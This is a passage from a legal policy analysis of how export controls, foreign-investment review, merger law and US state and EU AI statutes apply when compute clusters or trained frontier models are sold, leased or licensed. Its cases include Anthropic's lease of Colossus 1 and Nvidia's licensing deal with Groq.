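Lawyers object most strongly to BIS applying its reading of the headquarters requirement to past transactions. BIS says the requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where a covered company receives the chips or is their end user. In its view, suppliers have needed a licence since 2023 if a covered company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. It advises companies that broke the requirement under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review considers this reading retroactive because many companies had believed that such rentals were lawful.

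BIS's earlier advice supports a fair argument that chips don't generally need a licence just because Chinese customers are their main users. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS treated providing computing power as outside the regulations. In a later policy statement, it warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would train models for weapons or military-intelligence uses in China. Much of that warning would have been unnecessary if all chips used mainly by Chinese customers needed a licence.

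BIS's reply rests on the wording of the 2023 rule, which covered chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, not just chips sold to one. That reading of "for" is possible, and it fits a data centre built to serve a single Chinese customer. It is harder to defend for an operator whose Chinese business slowly grew to more than half of its total.

The new section 744.24 is less vulnerable to this objection because it applies to future transfers. But it also affects owners who bought their chips when renting them to Chinese companies seemed lawful, and 90 days is a short time to obtain a licence or replace a major customer.

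A chip seller must also get information about how a data centre screens its customers, and the data centre must find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. Indirect access is harder still to check, because a data centre may have to find out who its customers' models are for.

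Some sellers have responded by going further than the law requires. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* relays reports that sellers now refuse to supply cloud companies with any Chinese customers, and that Nvidia has paused server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A provider that rents 50 chips to a Chinese company may not need a licence, but it could still lose its supplier.

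The government argues that controls on shipping chips achieve little if the same companies can rent them in a neighboring country. When BIS announced the rule, it said the rule would bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. The ownership checks serve the same aim, since a Chinese company could otherwise rent chips through a subsidiary with a different name. But the checks rely on what customers disclose, and the rule gives BIS no technical means of seeing where a chip is or how it is being used. The proposed Chip Security Act would address location.

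### The Remote Access Security Act

WilmerHale also doubts whether existing law gives BIS the authority for every part of the rule. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would expressly let it control access to chips through the cloud. WilmerHale notes that this support seemed to assume that BIS needed a change in the law.

BIS probably has its strongest case with new chips, because shipping them to a foreign data centre is clearly an export. For chips that are already installed, it has to show that a change of tenant changes their end use. The definition of an in-country transfer allows that argument, but the argument fits poorly with BIS's old advice that renting out compute is not an export.

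The bill would make the argument largely unnecessary. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access by foreign persons to items under its jurisdiction. Those items include chips inside the United States, so BIS could apparently control rentals from American data centres, which the November rule does not cover.

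The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The Senate had not passed it by late November. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

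## Investment screening, merger review and reporting of computing clusters

A Chinese company that bought a running cluster inside the United States would need no export licence, but the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials chaired by the Treasury Secretary, might review the purchase for risks to national security. The President can block a deal on the committee's recommendation. Because CFIUS review depends on a change of control, a foreign company can face more scrutiny for buying a data centre than for building one.

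### Buying and building under CFIUS

CFIUS can review any deal, at any price, that could give a foreign person control of a US business. The examples in US Treasury's *§ 800.301*, part of the CFIUS regulations, show what counts as a business. A foreign company that arranges its own finance, builds a plant, buys equipment and hires staff has not acquired a US business. The regulations call this a "greenfield" investment. Buying an empty warehouse doesn't count as acquiring a business either, but buying one with its staff, customer list, equipment and software does.

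By the same reasoning, a foreign company could build a 100 MW data centre in Ohio and fill it with new chips without a CFIUS review of control, but CFIUS could review its purchase of an identical data centre already operating next door. Closing the data centre before the sale might not prevent a review. In an example in the regulations, a bankrupt maker of armoured vehicles that stopped work a year earlier still counts as a business because its factory works and key staff have agreed to return.

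Separate assets are easier to buy without review than a whole business. A foreign purchase of software alone is not a purchase of a US business, and the same seems to be true of model weights sold alone, although the regulations don't mention them. A buyer could apparently also remove the chips from a cluster without taking on its staff or customers. But splitting up a purchase to escape review would be risky, since CFIUS can also review deals structured to evade the law.

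Under the CFIUS regulations published on GovInfo, an ordinary loan from a foreign bank does not trigger a review, even if the borrower pledges chips or other assets as security. CFIUS will accept a filing once an actual or threatened default makes it likely that the lender will take control.

The main exception for new construction concerns land near military bases. In 2022 the Treasury decided that CFIUS could not review a Chinese firm's land purchase near an Air Force base in North Dakota, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The Treasury has since added bases to the list CFIUS covers. Also in 2022, MineOne, a company owned mostly by Chinese nationals, bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and installed bitcoin-mining equipment. CFIUS learned of the purchase from a public tip, and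 President Biden ordered MineOne to sell in May 2024.

Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service lists two main cases in which companies must file. One is a foreign government's acquisition of a substantial interest in a sensitive business, which generally means that a buyer at least 49% owned by the government takes at least 25% of the votes. The other involves a business that produces certain export-controlled technology. A data centre can count as sensitive if it adjoins a submarine cable landing, develops controlled hardware or AI systems, or holds sensitive personal data, according to ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns*. A data centre that only runs chips for customers may meet none of these criteria, so a foreign buyer might not have to tell CFIUS in advance.

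Not reporting a deal to CFIUS is risky because CFIUS can review an unreported deal at any time, even after it closes. In April 2024 HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought part of the chip business of EMCORE, a New Jersey manufacturer, for about $3 million. President Trump ordered HieFo to give it up in January 2026. If CFIUS had cleared the purchase, HieFo would have been largely protected from later action.

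Outright refusals are rare. In 2025 CFIUS received 207 full notices and 140 shorter declarations. It imposed conditions in 25 cases, and companies abandoned seven deals because of security concerns. For an AI cluster, conditions can matter more than a refusal because they can restrict for years how the new owner runs it. Without them, a buyer whose purchase CFIUS has cleared could later switch the chips to another use and not face a second review.

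Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises on CFIUS cases, says the committee looks hardest at AI agents, and that data centres are also a top concern (MLex, 2026). The gap for new construction may narrow, because President Trump's America First Investment Policy of 2025 tells officials to consider wider powers over greenfield investments (Dechert, *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, 2026). The Treasury expects to introduce a faster process for frequent investors in 2027 (Fitzgerald, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, 2026).

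### The British Act covers assets and British buyers

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to both British and foreign buyers. A buyer needs approval before its shares or votes in a company pass 25%, 50% or 75%, if that company does specified work in one of 17 sensitive sectors. These include AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. A deal completed without the required approval is void.

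Ministers can also "call in" other deals for review, including purchases of land, equipment, software and algorithms. Under the Act, someone acquires an asset by gaining a right to use it, to use it more than before, or to control how others use it. That wording seems broad enough to include a lease of a cluster or a licence to run a model. In 2022, in the first prohibition under the Act, ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

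Asset deals require no advance notice, and the government has said it expects to call them in for review much less often than purchases of companies. Ministers generally have six months after learning of a deal to call it in, and can't do so more than five years after it happened.

The government is also revising the list of deals that need approval. In July 2025 it proposed adding all data centres that third parties operate, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). In its March 2026 response, it promised amendments to clarify the definition of data infrastructure and narrowed the proposed AI category to companies that create or modify AI systems, so most companies that only use them would fall outside it. Some respondents wanted a threshold based on computing power, but the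 government's planned revisions did not include one. The UK government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* confirms that the existing rules apply until new regulations take effect.

### US merger review and the size of a cluster

A deal between two American companies does not face CFIUS review, but it may require a merger filing. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to many large purchases of shares or assets to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before closing. The main threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million. Deals between that amount and about $535 million require a filing only if the companies are also large enough. Purchases of new goods in the ordinary course of business are exempt. A company can therefore spend billions on chips from Nvidia without filing, but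 might have to file to buy a running data centre business for much less.

Under the Clayton Act, US antitrust agencies can challenge a purchase that may substantially lessen competition. They measure this risk partly by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume harm if a merger raises the total by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

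In the earlier example, the buyer of four clusters of 100,000 H100s each would barely affect the index. Each cluster held about 0.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for a total of about 2%. The clusters contribute 4 × 0.5², or 1 point, under four separate owners and 2², or 4 points, under one. The index rises by 3 points, so the purchases would look harmless on this measure, however much they sped up the buyer's training.

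The agencies might define a narrower market, such as large clusters available to rent in the United States, and find a bigger effect on competition. They can also consider whether companies would compete less on quality, which could include the safety of their models. But merger law gives them no general power to block a purchase on the grounds that the combined compute could train a dangerous model.

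### Licence-and-hire deals

A company can get much of a rival's technology and staff without buying the rival. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Groq's chief executive and most of its software engineers and hardware designers joined Nvidia. Groq did not file the deal for antitrust review, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*.

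US merger filing rules can treat an exclusive patent licence as the purchase of an asset, because the owner gives up its own right to use the invention. A non-exclusive licence normally needs no filing, since the owner keeps that right. Developers can easily license model weights non-exclusively because they keep their own copy.

The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny through its licensing deal with Groq, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have called such deals "de facto mergers". Nvidia says that it did not acquire Groq and that Groq remains independent. The deal moved designs and people to Nvidia, but Groq still sells cloud computing and was raising $350 million in August 2026.

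Intent matters here, unlike under most new-capacity rules. Under a federal rule, officials must disregard any device used to avoid a merger filing and judge the deal by its substance. The price counts against Nvidia, since investors had last valued all of Groq at about $7 billion. But a buyer can have good reasons to want the engineers and the designs without the cloud business.

People familiar with the inquiry told reporters that the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. At the 2025 maximum of $53,088 a day, a year-long violation would cost about $19 million, or 0.1% of the reported price. Such a fine would do little to deter another buyer. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* finds that other large companies in AI also use licences, hiring, infrastructure commitments and minority stakes instead of formal mergers.

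### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 is the clearest case in 2026 of one AI company taking over the use of another's running cluster. SpaceX agreed to provide the site's entire capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, within a month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Building an equivalent site could have taken years.

Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to Constantin (2026), *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. This gave SpaceX its own reasons to rent the cluster out. Tom's Hardware reported in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* that Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly to serve its customers. The lease therefore isn't an example of a company assembling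 clusters for a record training run.

Either side can end Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the contract's total value over three years, but at the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, each side can count on only about $3.75 billion of business at a time.

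None of the ownership reviews fits this deal well. CFIUS had no foreign buyer to examine. Even a foreign tenant might have avoided review, because US Treasury's *§ 800.249* counts a long lease as a transaction only if the tenant makes almost all the business decisions "as if it were the owner". SpaceX still owns the cluster, and the agreements with Anthropic are for cloud services. The agreements resemble an example in the regulations in which a foreign company needs no review to buy a US factory's entire annual output under a long-term contract.

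A contract for cloud services also normally needs no merger filing, because it doesn't transfer shares or assets. General antitrust law still applies, so officials could act if, for example, SpaceX used its position as landlord to weaken a competitor. FTC staff have warned that partnerships between the largest cloud providers and AI developers could affect other companies' access to computing power and make it harder for developers to switch providers (FTC 2025).

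A change of tenant does not normally reopen a site's environmental approvals. Willison notes that the gas turbines at Colossus 1 first ran without Clean Air Act permits because the operator classed them as temporary. Opponents could challenge the turbines regardless of who used the chips, but the lease created no new decision for them to contest.

Such leases have become a large business. By November 2026, SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue by renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

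The table compares ways of obtaining compute or AI technology. The CFIUS column is for foreign buyers, and the last column is for deals above the filing thresholds.

| Deal | CFIUS | UK Act | US merger filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a new data centre | Usually no, except near listed sites | Ministers could call in the land or equipment purchase | Usually no |
| Buy a running data centre business | Yes, though filing is often voluntary | Approval needed for shares in some companies; otherwise possible call-in | Usually yes |
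| Take a non-exclusive licence and hire staff | Licence alone, no; with enough staff and assets, possibly | Possible call-in of the licence | Usually no |
| Rent a whole cluster | Only if the tenant runs the business like an owner | Possible call-in | Usually no |

### The order that covered acquisition

The United States once tried to make acquiring compute reportable in itself. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which also imposed duties on developers of powerful models, required those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power to the federal government. The requirement therefore applied to buyers even if someone else had built the cluster.

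Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, communicated at more than 100 gigabits a second and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. At the H100 speed used in the earlier example, that is:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

Each of the four clusters in that example has 100,000 chips and would have been about 1% below the reporting threshold. The definition counted each data centre separately, so the buyer could have owned almost four times the threshold in total without reporting anything. Colossus 1 would have been well above the threshold.

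The order applied less clearly to a lease. As the owner, SpaceX would have had to report Colossus 1, but it is debatable whether a cloud customer "possesses" a cluster. The order also did not expressly require owners to name their customers, so the government could have known where Colossus 1 was without learning that Anthropic had taken it over.

In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to notify BIS if they had acquired, developed or come into possession of a large cluster, or planned to within six months. BIS could then have sent them questions. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^20 operations a second but raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies at first.

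President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final. That removed the instruction the proposal was based on, and the reporting system never took effect. Had it taken effect, the government would have learned of planned purchases, sometimes months ahead, but would have needed another law to stop one.

### A sale between two domestic companies

Suppose one American AI company buys another's data centre business, including a cluster of 100,000 H100s, for billions of dollars. The companies would normally have to file with the FTC and the Justice Department. The agencies could ask a court to block the sale, but only on competition grounds. The law keeps merger filings confidential, so officials responsible for AI safety would not automatically see them.

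Investors might hear about the sale first. A company listed on a US stock exchange generally has four business days to disclose a major agreement outside its ordinary business, while a private company may not have to announce one. SpaceX disclosed the price of Anthropic's lease because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Some private parties may have more power over the sale than the government does. A landlord, an electricity supplier or a bank that has lent money against the chips may have a contractual right to refuse consent to the sale. They would be protecting their own money and property, so they could approve a buyer whose plans for the cluster worried others.

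If both companies were British, ministers could review the sale and block it on national security grounds, but only if they found out about it. A sale of shares in a company that develops AI might require notification, but a company that sold only its chips would not have to notify them.

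## What AI laws require when a trained model changes owner

A company that buys a trained model needs no new data centre and may need no new chips, so the rules most likely to apply are those on the model itself. New York's legislature wrote a clause for this situation into the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025 but replaced before most of the act's duties had any practical effect.

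### New York's buyer clause

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) placed its duties on a "large developer", defined as a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on compute to train such models. A buyer who had never trained a model would not fit that definition, so the Act added a rule for sales. If a person transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient became the large developer and took on the Act's duties from then on.

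Before deploying a model, the large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place against "critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people from an AI-assisted weapon. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. A buyer who kept the model in-house would also have had to comply, because "deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

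The clause made the buyer the large developer only if the seller gave up all its rights to the model. If the seller kept the right to use the model in its own research, the buyer did not become the large developer. A licensee did not become the large developer either, even if it had the complete model file and permission to modify it. In both cases, the seller or licensor remained responsible for a model that another company was running.

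The clause also covered only rights, not files. A seller could sign away every right, pass its duties to the buyer, and still be able to run the model from weights left on a backup server. Running it might infringe the buyer's rights, but the Act did not require the seller to delete anything. The parties could also have disagreed about what "full" rights in a model were, because how far copyright protects numbers that a computer calculated is unsettled.

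A developer might have used the clause to escape liability by transferring a model to a new subsidiary with few assets. The first draft of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, guarded against this by requiring courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. Legislators dropped that provision before passing the bill but kept the buyer clause.

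### What replaced the clause

Governor Hochul signed the Act after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the changes brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect on its ninetieth day, around 19 March, so the buyer clause may technically have been in force for about a week before she signed the amendment.

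New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removes the clause that made a buyer the developer. It repeals the whole article and replaces it with one that has no such rule. The duties now fall on a "frontier developer", a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the 10^26-operation threshold. Hochul's stated objection was not about buyers, so the clause probably disappeared because legislators adopted California's definitions, which never had one.

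The amended law still refers to transfers once, in its rules for a higher tier of "large frontier developers" that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred".

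The law does not make clear who must renew the statement after a sale. Only large frontier developers have to file, which suggests that the duty stays with the seller. But another provision lets the office fine "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a statement, and the law never defines "large frontier model". A passage on shareholders also refers to "such owner", as if the drafters expected the model's owner to file. The office could use this wording to pursue a buyer. The narrower reading is stronger, because the fine applies to statements "required by this section" and the section requires them only from large frontier developers. The fine is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company that can afford a frontier model.

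The statement also does not have to mention the sale, because it only has to list the developer's names, addresses, main shareholders and contacts. The office can ask for more information and write rules on reporting, so it could require sellers to identify buyers. It probably could not use those powers to make a buyer count as a frontier developer.

The amendment also narrowed the requirement to report stolen weights. The 2025 text made a theft reportable if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law makes the theft itself reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, which may happen months after the theft.

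### Who is a frontier developer in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its definitions, as published by Counsel Stack, are almost identical to New York's new ones. In both states, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, not just by owning one.

The $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. Buying finished weights does not bring a company with $10 billion in revenue under either law, though both laws cover the small laboratory that trained them. The test counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it, so a share sale can change the developer's tier. If a company with $2 billion in revenue buys a laboratory with $100 million, the laboratory becomes a large frontier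 developer. Conversely, a laboratory that earns $300 million within a much larger group could drop out of the higher tier if the group sells it to a smaller owner.

Neither law specifies when the change takes effect. The test is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, but it does not specify whether to include what the new parent earned before it became an affiliate. If that revenue counts, the laboratory moves into the higher category on the day of the sale; otherwise, it may have until the following year.

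All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require the same report. The report must give the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of any work by outside evaluators. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

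Neither law defines "substantially modified", and large developers set their own test in their frameworks. The more important limit for a sale is that only a frontier developer has to produce the report. A buyer whose own training used no more than 10^26 operations could remove a model's safety training and release the result without reporting anything.

The sale can trigger a duty for the seller. Both laws define "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which includes handing over the weights. A laboratory that sells an unreleased frontier model would therefore have to publish a transparency report by the time of the sale. If it had already released the same model, it would not need to publish a new one. An exception covers models supplied mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate them, and a sale to a buyer who plans to continue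 the training might qualify.

Two companies could together produce a frontier model without either becoming a frontier developer. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and sells it to a buyer, who adds 3 × 10^25 of further training. Both laws count the original training along with later changes, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used" enough compute to pass the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. A regulator could reply that the threshold includes the original training, so the buyer should count the seller's work as its own. That reading fits the purpose of the laws better than their wording. New York's definition of "person" also includes a group "acting in concert", which might cover a seller and buyer who planned the split together.

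### The European Union's provider rules

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Providers must keep technical documentation and inform companies that build products on the model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

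A company that buys a model already on the EU market did not develop or commission it, and was not the first to supply it there. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 25 deals with this by treating anyone who puts their own name on an existing system as its provider. The Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. The European Commission could argue that a buyer who sells the model under its own brand has taken the provider's place, but that would require a strained reading of the definition of "provider".

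The rules are clearer if the buyer changes the model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that makes a significant change becomes the provider of the modified model. The indicative threshold for a significant change is more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that threshold is 10^26 operations, which the cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would take about 29 days to perform.

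If the buyer doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk. The same cluster would pass that threshold in under a day. A buyer who gets the training records along with the weights can therefore do 30 times as much further training before reaching the threshold. Both thresholds measure the compute used to modify a model, not how the modification changes what it does, and removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant.

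The provider of a model placed on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 sought to delay other parts of the Act but did not change that deadline. After a share sale, the provider is the same company and keeps the later deadline. It is unclear whether the buyer in an asset sale would inherit it, because that buyer may not be a provider at all. A buyer who modified an old model enough to become the provider of a new one would presumably have to comply immediately.

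Under the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if the use does not affect people's rights. This exclusion would cover a model that summarises the company's meeting notes, but probably not one that writes the software it sells.

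### One model, three deals

Suppose a laboratory with $100 million in annual revenue has trained one model, using 3 × 10^26 operations and $300 million of compute, and released it in the United States and the EU in early 2026. In 2027, a software company with $2 billion in revenue that has never trained a model obtains this one and uses it only inside its own business, including in New York. The table shows who would have the duties, assuming the laboratory keeps no rights to the model after an asset sale.

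| Deal | New York's 2025 text | California and New York in 2027 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale | Laboratory | Laboratory, which moves up to the large tier | Laboratory |
| Asset sale | Buyer | Not the buyer; the laboratory's remaining duties are unclear | Not addressed |
| Non-exclusive licence | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory |

The share sale leads to the most regulation in the two states. The laboratory now has a large parent, so it must publish a risk framework that covers internal use and send the states regular summaries of the risks. In New York it must also file a disclosure statement. Neither law addresses whether a parent company is a "third party". If it is, giving the parent the weights is a deployment. If not, the parent's work with the model may count as the laboratory's own internal use, or the laws may not cover it at all.

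After the purchase, the buyer could also move the weights to a sister company that has never trained a model, much as BT moved its Dublin data centres between its own companies. The laws add up affiliates' revenue but do not extend the developer's duties to them. The laboratory would still be a large frontier developer, but it would no longer have the model.

After an asset sale, the software company can run the same model on the same machines without publishing or reporting anything under either state's law, even if the model causes a serious incident. The laboratory must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but a model it has sold outright is arguably no longer one of them, and a laboratory that has closed cannot report anything. New York would not receive a renewed disclosure statement, because the laboratory's revenue was too low for it to have filed one.

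Employees who moved to the buyer with the model would apparently lose SB 53's whistleblower protections too, because they would no longer work for a frontier developer. Negligence law would still apply to the buyer, but usually only after someone had been hurt.

In the EU, the asset buyer might avoid the duties either because it may not be a provider or because its internal use may be exempt. The exemption depends on what the software company does with the model. Of these laws, only New York's 2025 text would clearly have covered this buyer.

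A laboratory that grants a non-exclusive licence keeps its duties but may not be able to see how the licensee uses the model. In New York, the laboratory has 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, but the licensee has no legal duty to tell the laboratory. A careful laboratory would require prompt notice in the contract. It could also withhold the model file and let the customer use the model only on servers the laboratory controls.

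### The repealed export control on weights

The United States briefly had a rule that applied directly to model weights sold to a foreign buyer. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a control, ECCN 4E091, on the weights of what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". It covered unpublished weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a companion rule extended it to some weights produced abroad.

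BIS also worried about transfers that began inside the United States. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes a warning to American cloud companies that if they train an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and give it the weights, the subsidiary might send them to its parent.

BIS never enforced the control. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to start complying, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The November 2026 rule on remote access then removed both ECCN 4E091 and the companion rule, as Holland & Knight explains.

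The control would have required a licence, or an exception, to sell closed weights abroad, but it would not have applied to a sale between two American companies that kept the weights in the country. Without the control, an American laboratory selling weights to a foreign company faces mainly the older restrictions on weapons and military-intelligence uses. CFIUS probably could not review a sale of only the weights. The laboratory might therefore face less scrutiny for selling its best model to a Japanese company than a Malaysian operator would for selling the same company 1,000 used chips.

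### Three federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to regulate the most powerful models nationally. Like the state laws, the bill looks first at who trained a model, and it defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that companies that only use AI tools built by others would have the lightest requirements. A company that bought a model outright and ran it alone would not count as a frontier developer either, though it would have far more control over the model than an ordinary customer does.

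The bill has two higher tiers, which depend on the revenue and AI spending of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the thresholds as $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending for the large tier, and $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending for the very large tier. Developers would recalculate these totals on the first day of each month, so a share sale could move a laboratory into a higher tier within weeks. A laboratory that entered the large tier would normally have 90 days to publish a risk framework.

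The July text defines affiliates only as companies that control one another, or share a controlling owner, "through an intermediary". Under a literal reading, a parent that held the laboratory's shares directly would not be an affiliate, and its money would not count. This looks like a drafting mistake, since California's version includes direct control. The definition of AI spending lists training, fine-tuning and modification but not the price of a finished model, so it is also unclear how it applies to companies that grow by acquisition.

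Unlike the state laws, FRONTIER defines a "substantial modification". It means a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and one example is releasing the weights. Regulators might decide that transferring the weights to a single buyer also qualifies. The seller would then have to reassess the risks, but the buyer would have no new duties.

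The bill could also remove the one reference to transfers in New York's law. Section 9(b) of the July version would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trahan's November revision would let states keep laws that are more protective.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would apply to a private sale only if giving the weights to one buyer counted as a release. A buyer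 who then kept the model in-house would not be releasing it. Under the SAFE AI Act, the buyer's liability would depend on whether "developer" included a company that acquired a finished model. Evaluators at the seller's offices would lose access to the model unless the buyer had to admit them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026 that comes closer to addressing internal use. It would require risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The deployment requirement could apply to a buyer who had trained nothing, as long as it bound whoever deployed the model.

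None of these proposals is law. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety audits. A company outside that group could buy a signatory's model without having agreed to those measures.

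### Capable models below the threshold

Even a perfect buyer clause would not apply to a model that the law never covered. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all set their thresholds at 10^26 training operations, and some of the most capable models now take fewer to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

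The state laws do not require transparency reports or risk frameworks for these models. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of a larger model, but the duties cover only frontier models. If it sold a smaller model, the buyer could release an altered version without a report, as Anthropic could have. Companies may publish safety information voluntarily, but a buyer would not have to keep doing so.

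OpenAI made a similar choice in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less compute in pre-training than its predecessor, although the earlier trend suggested about 10^27 operations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of that size would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of that year, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers. Researchers had meanwhile found cheaper ways to improve performance. This is weaker evidence than Kaplan's, because the legal threshold also counts training after pre-training, and Epoch AI expected pre-training to grow again.

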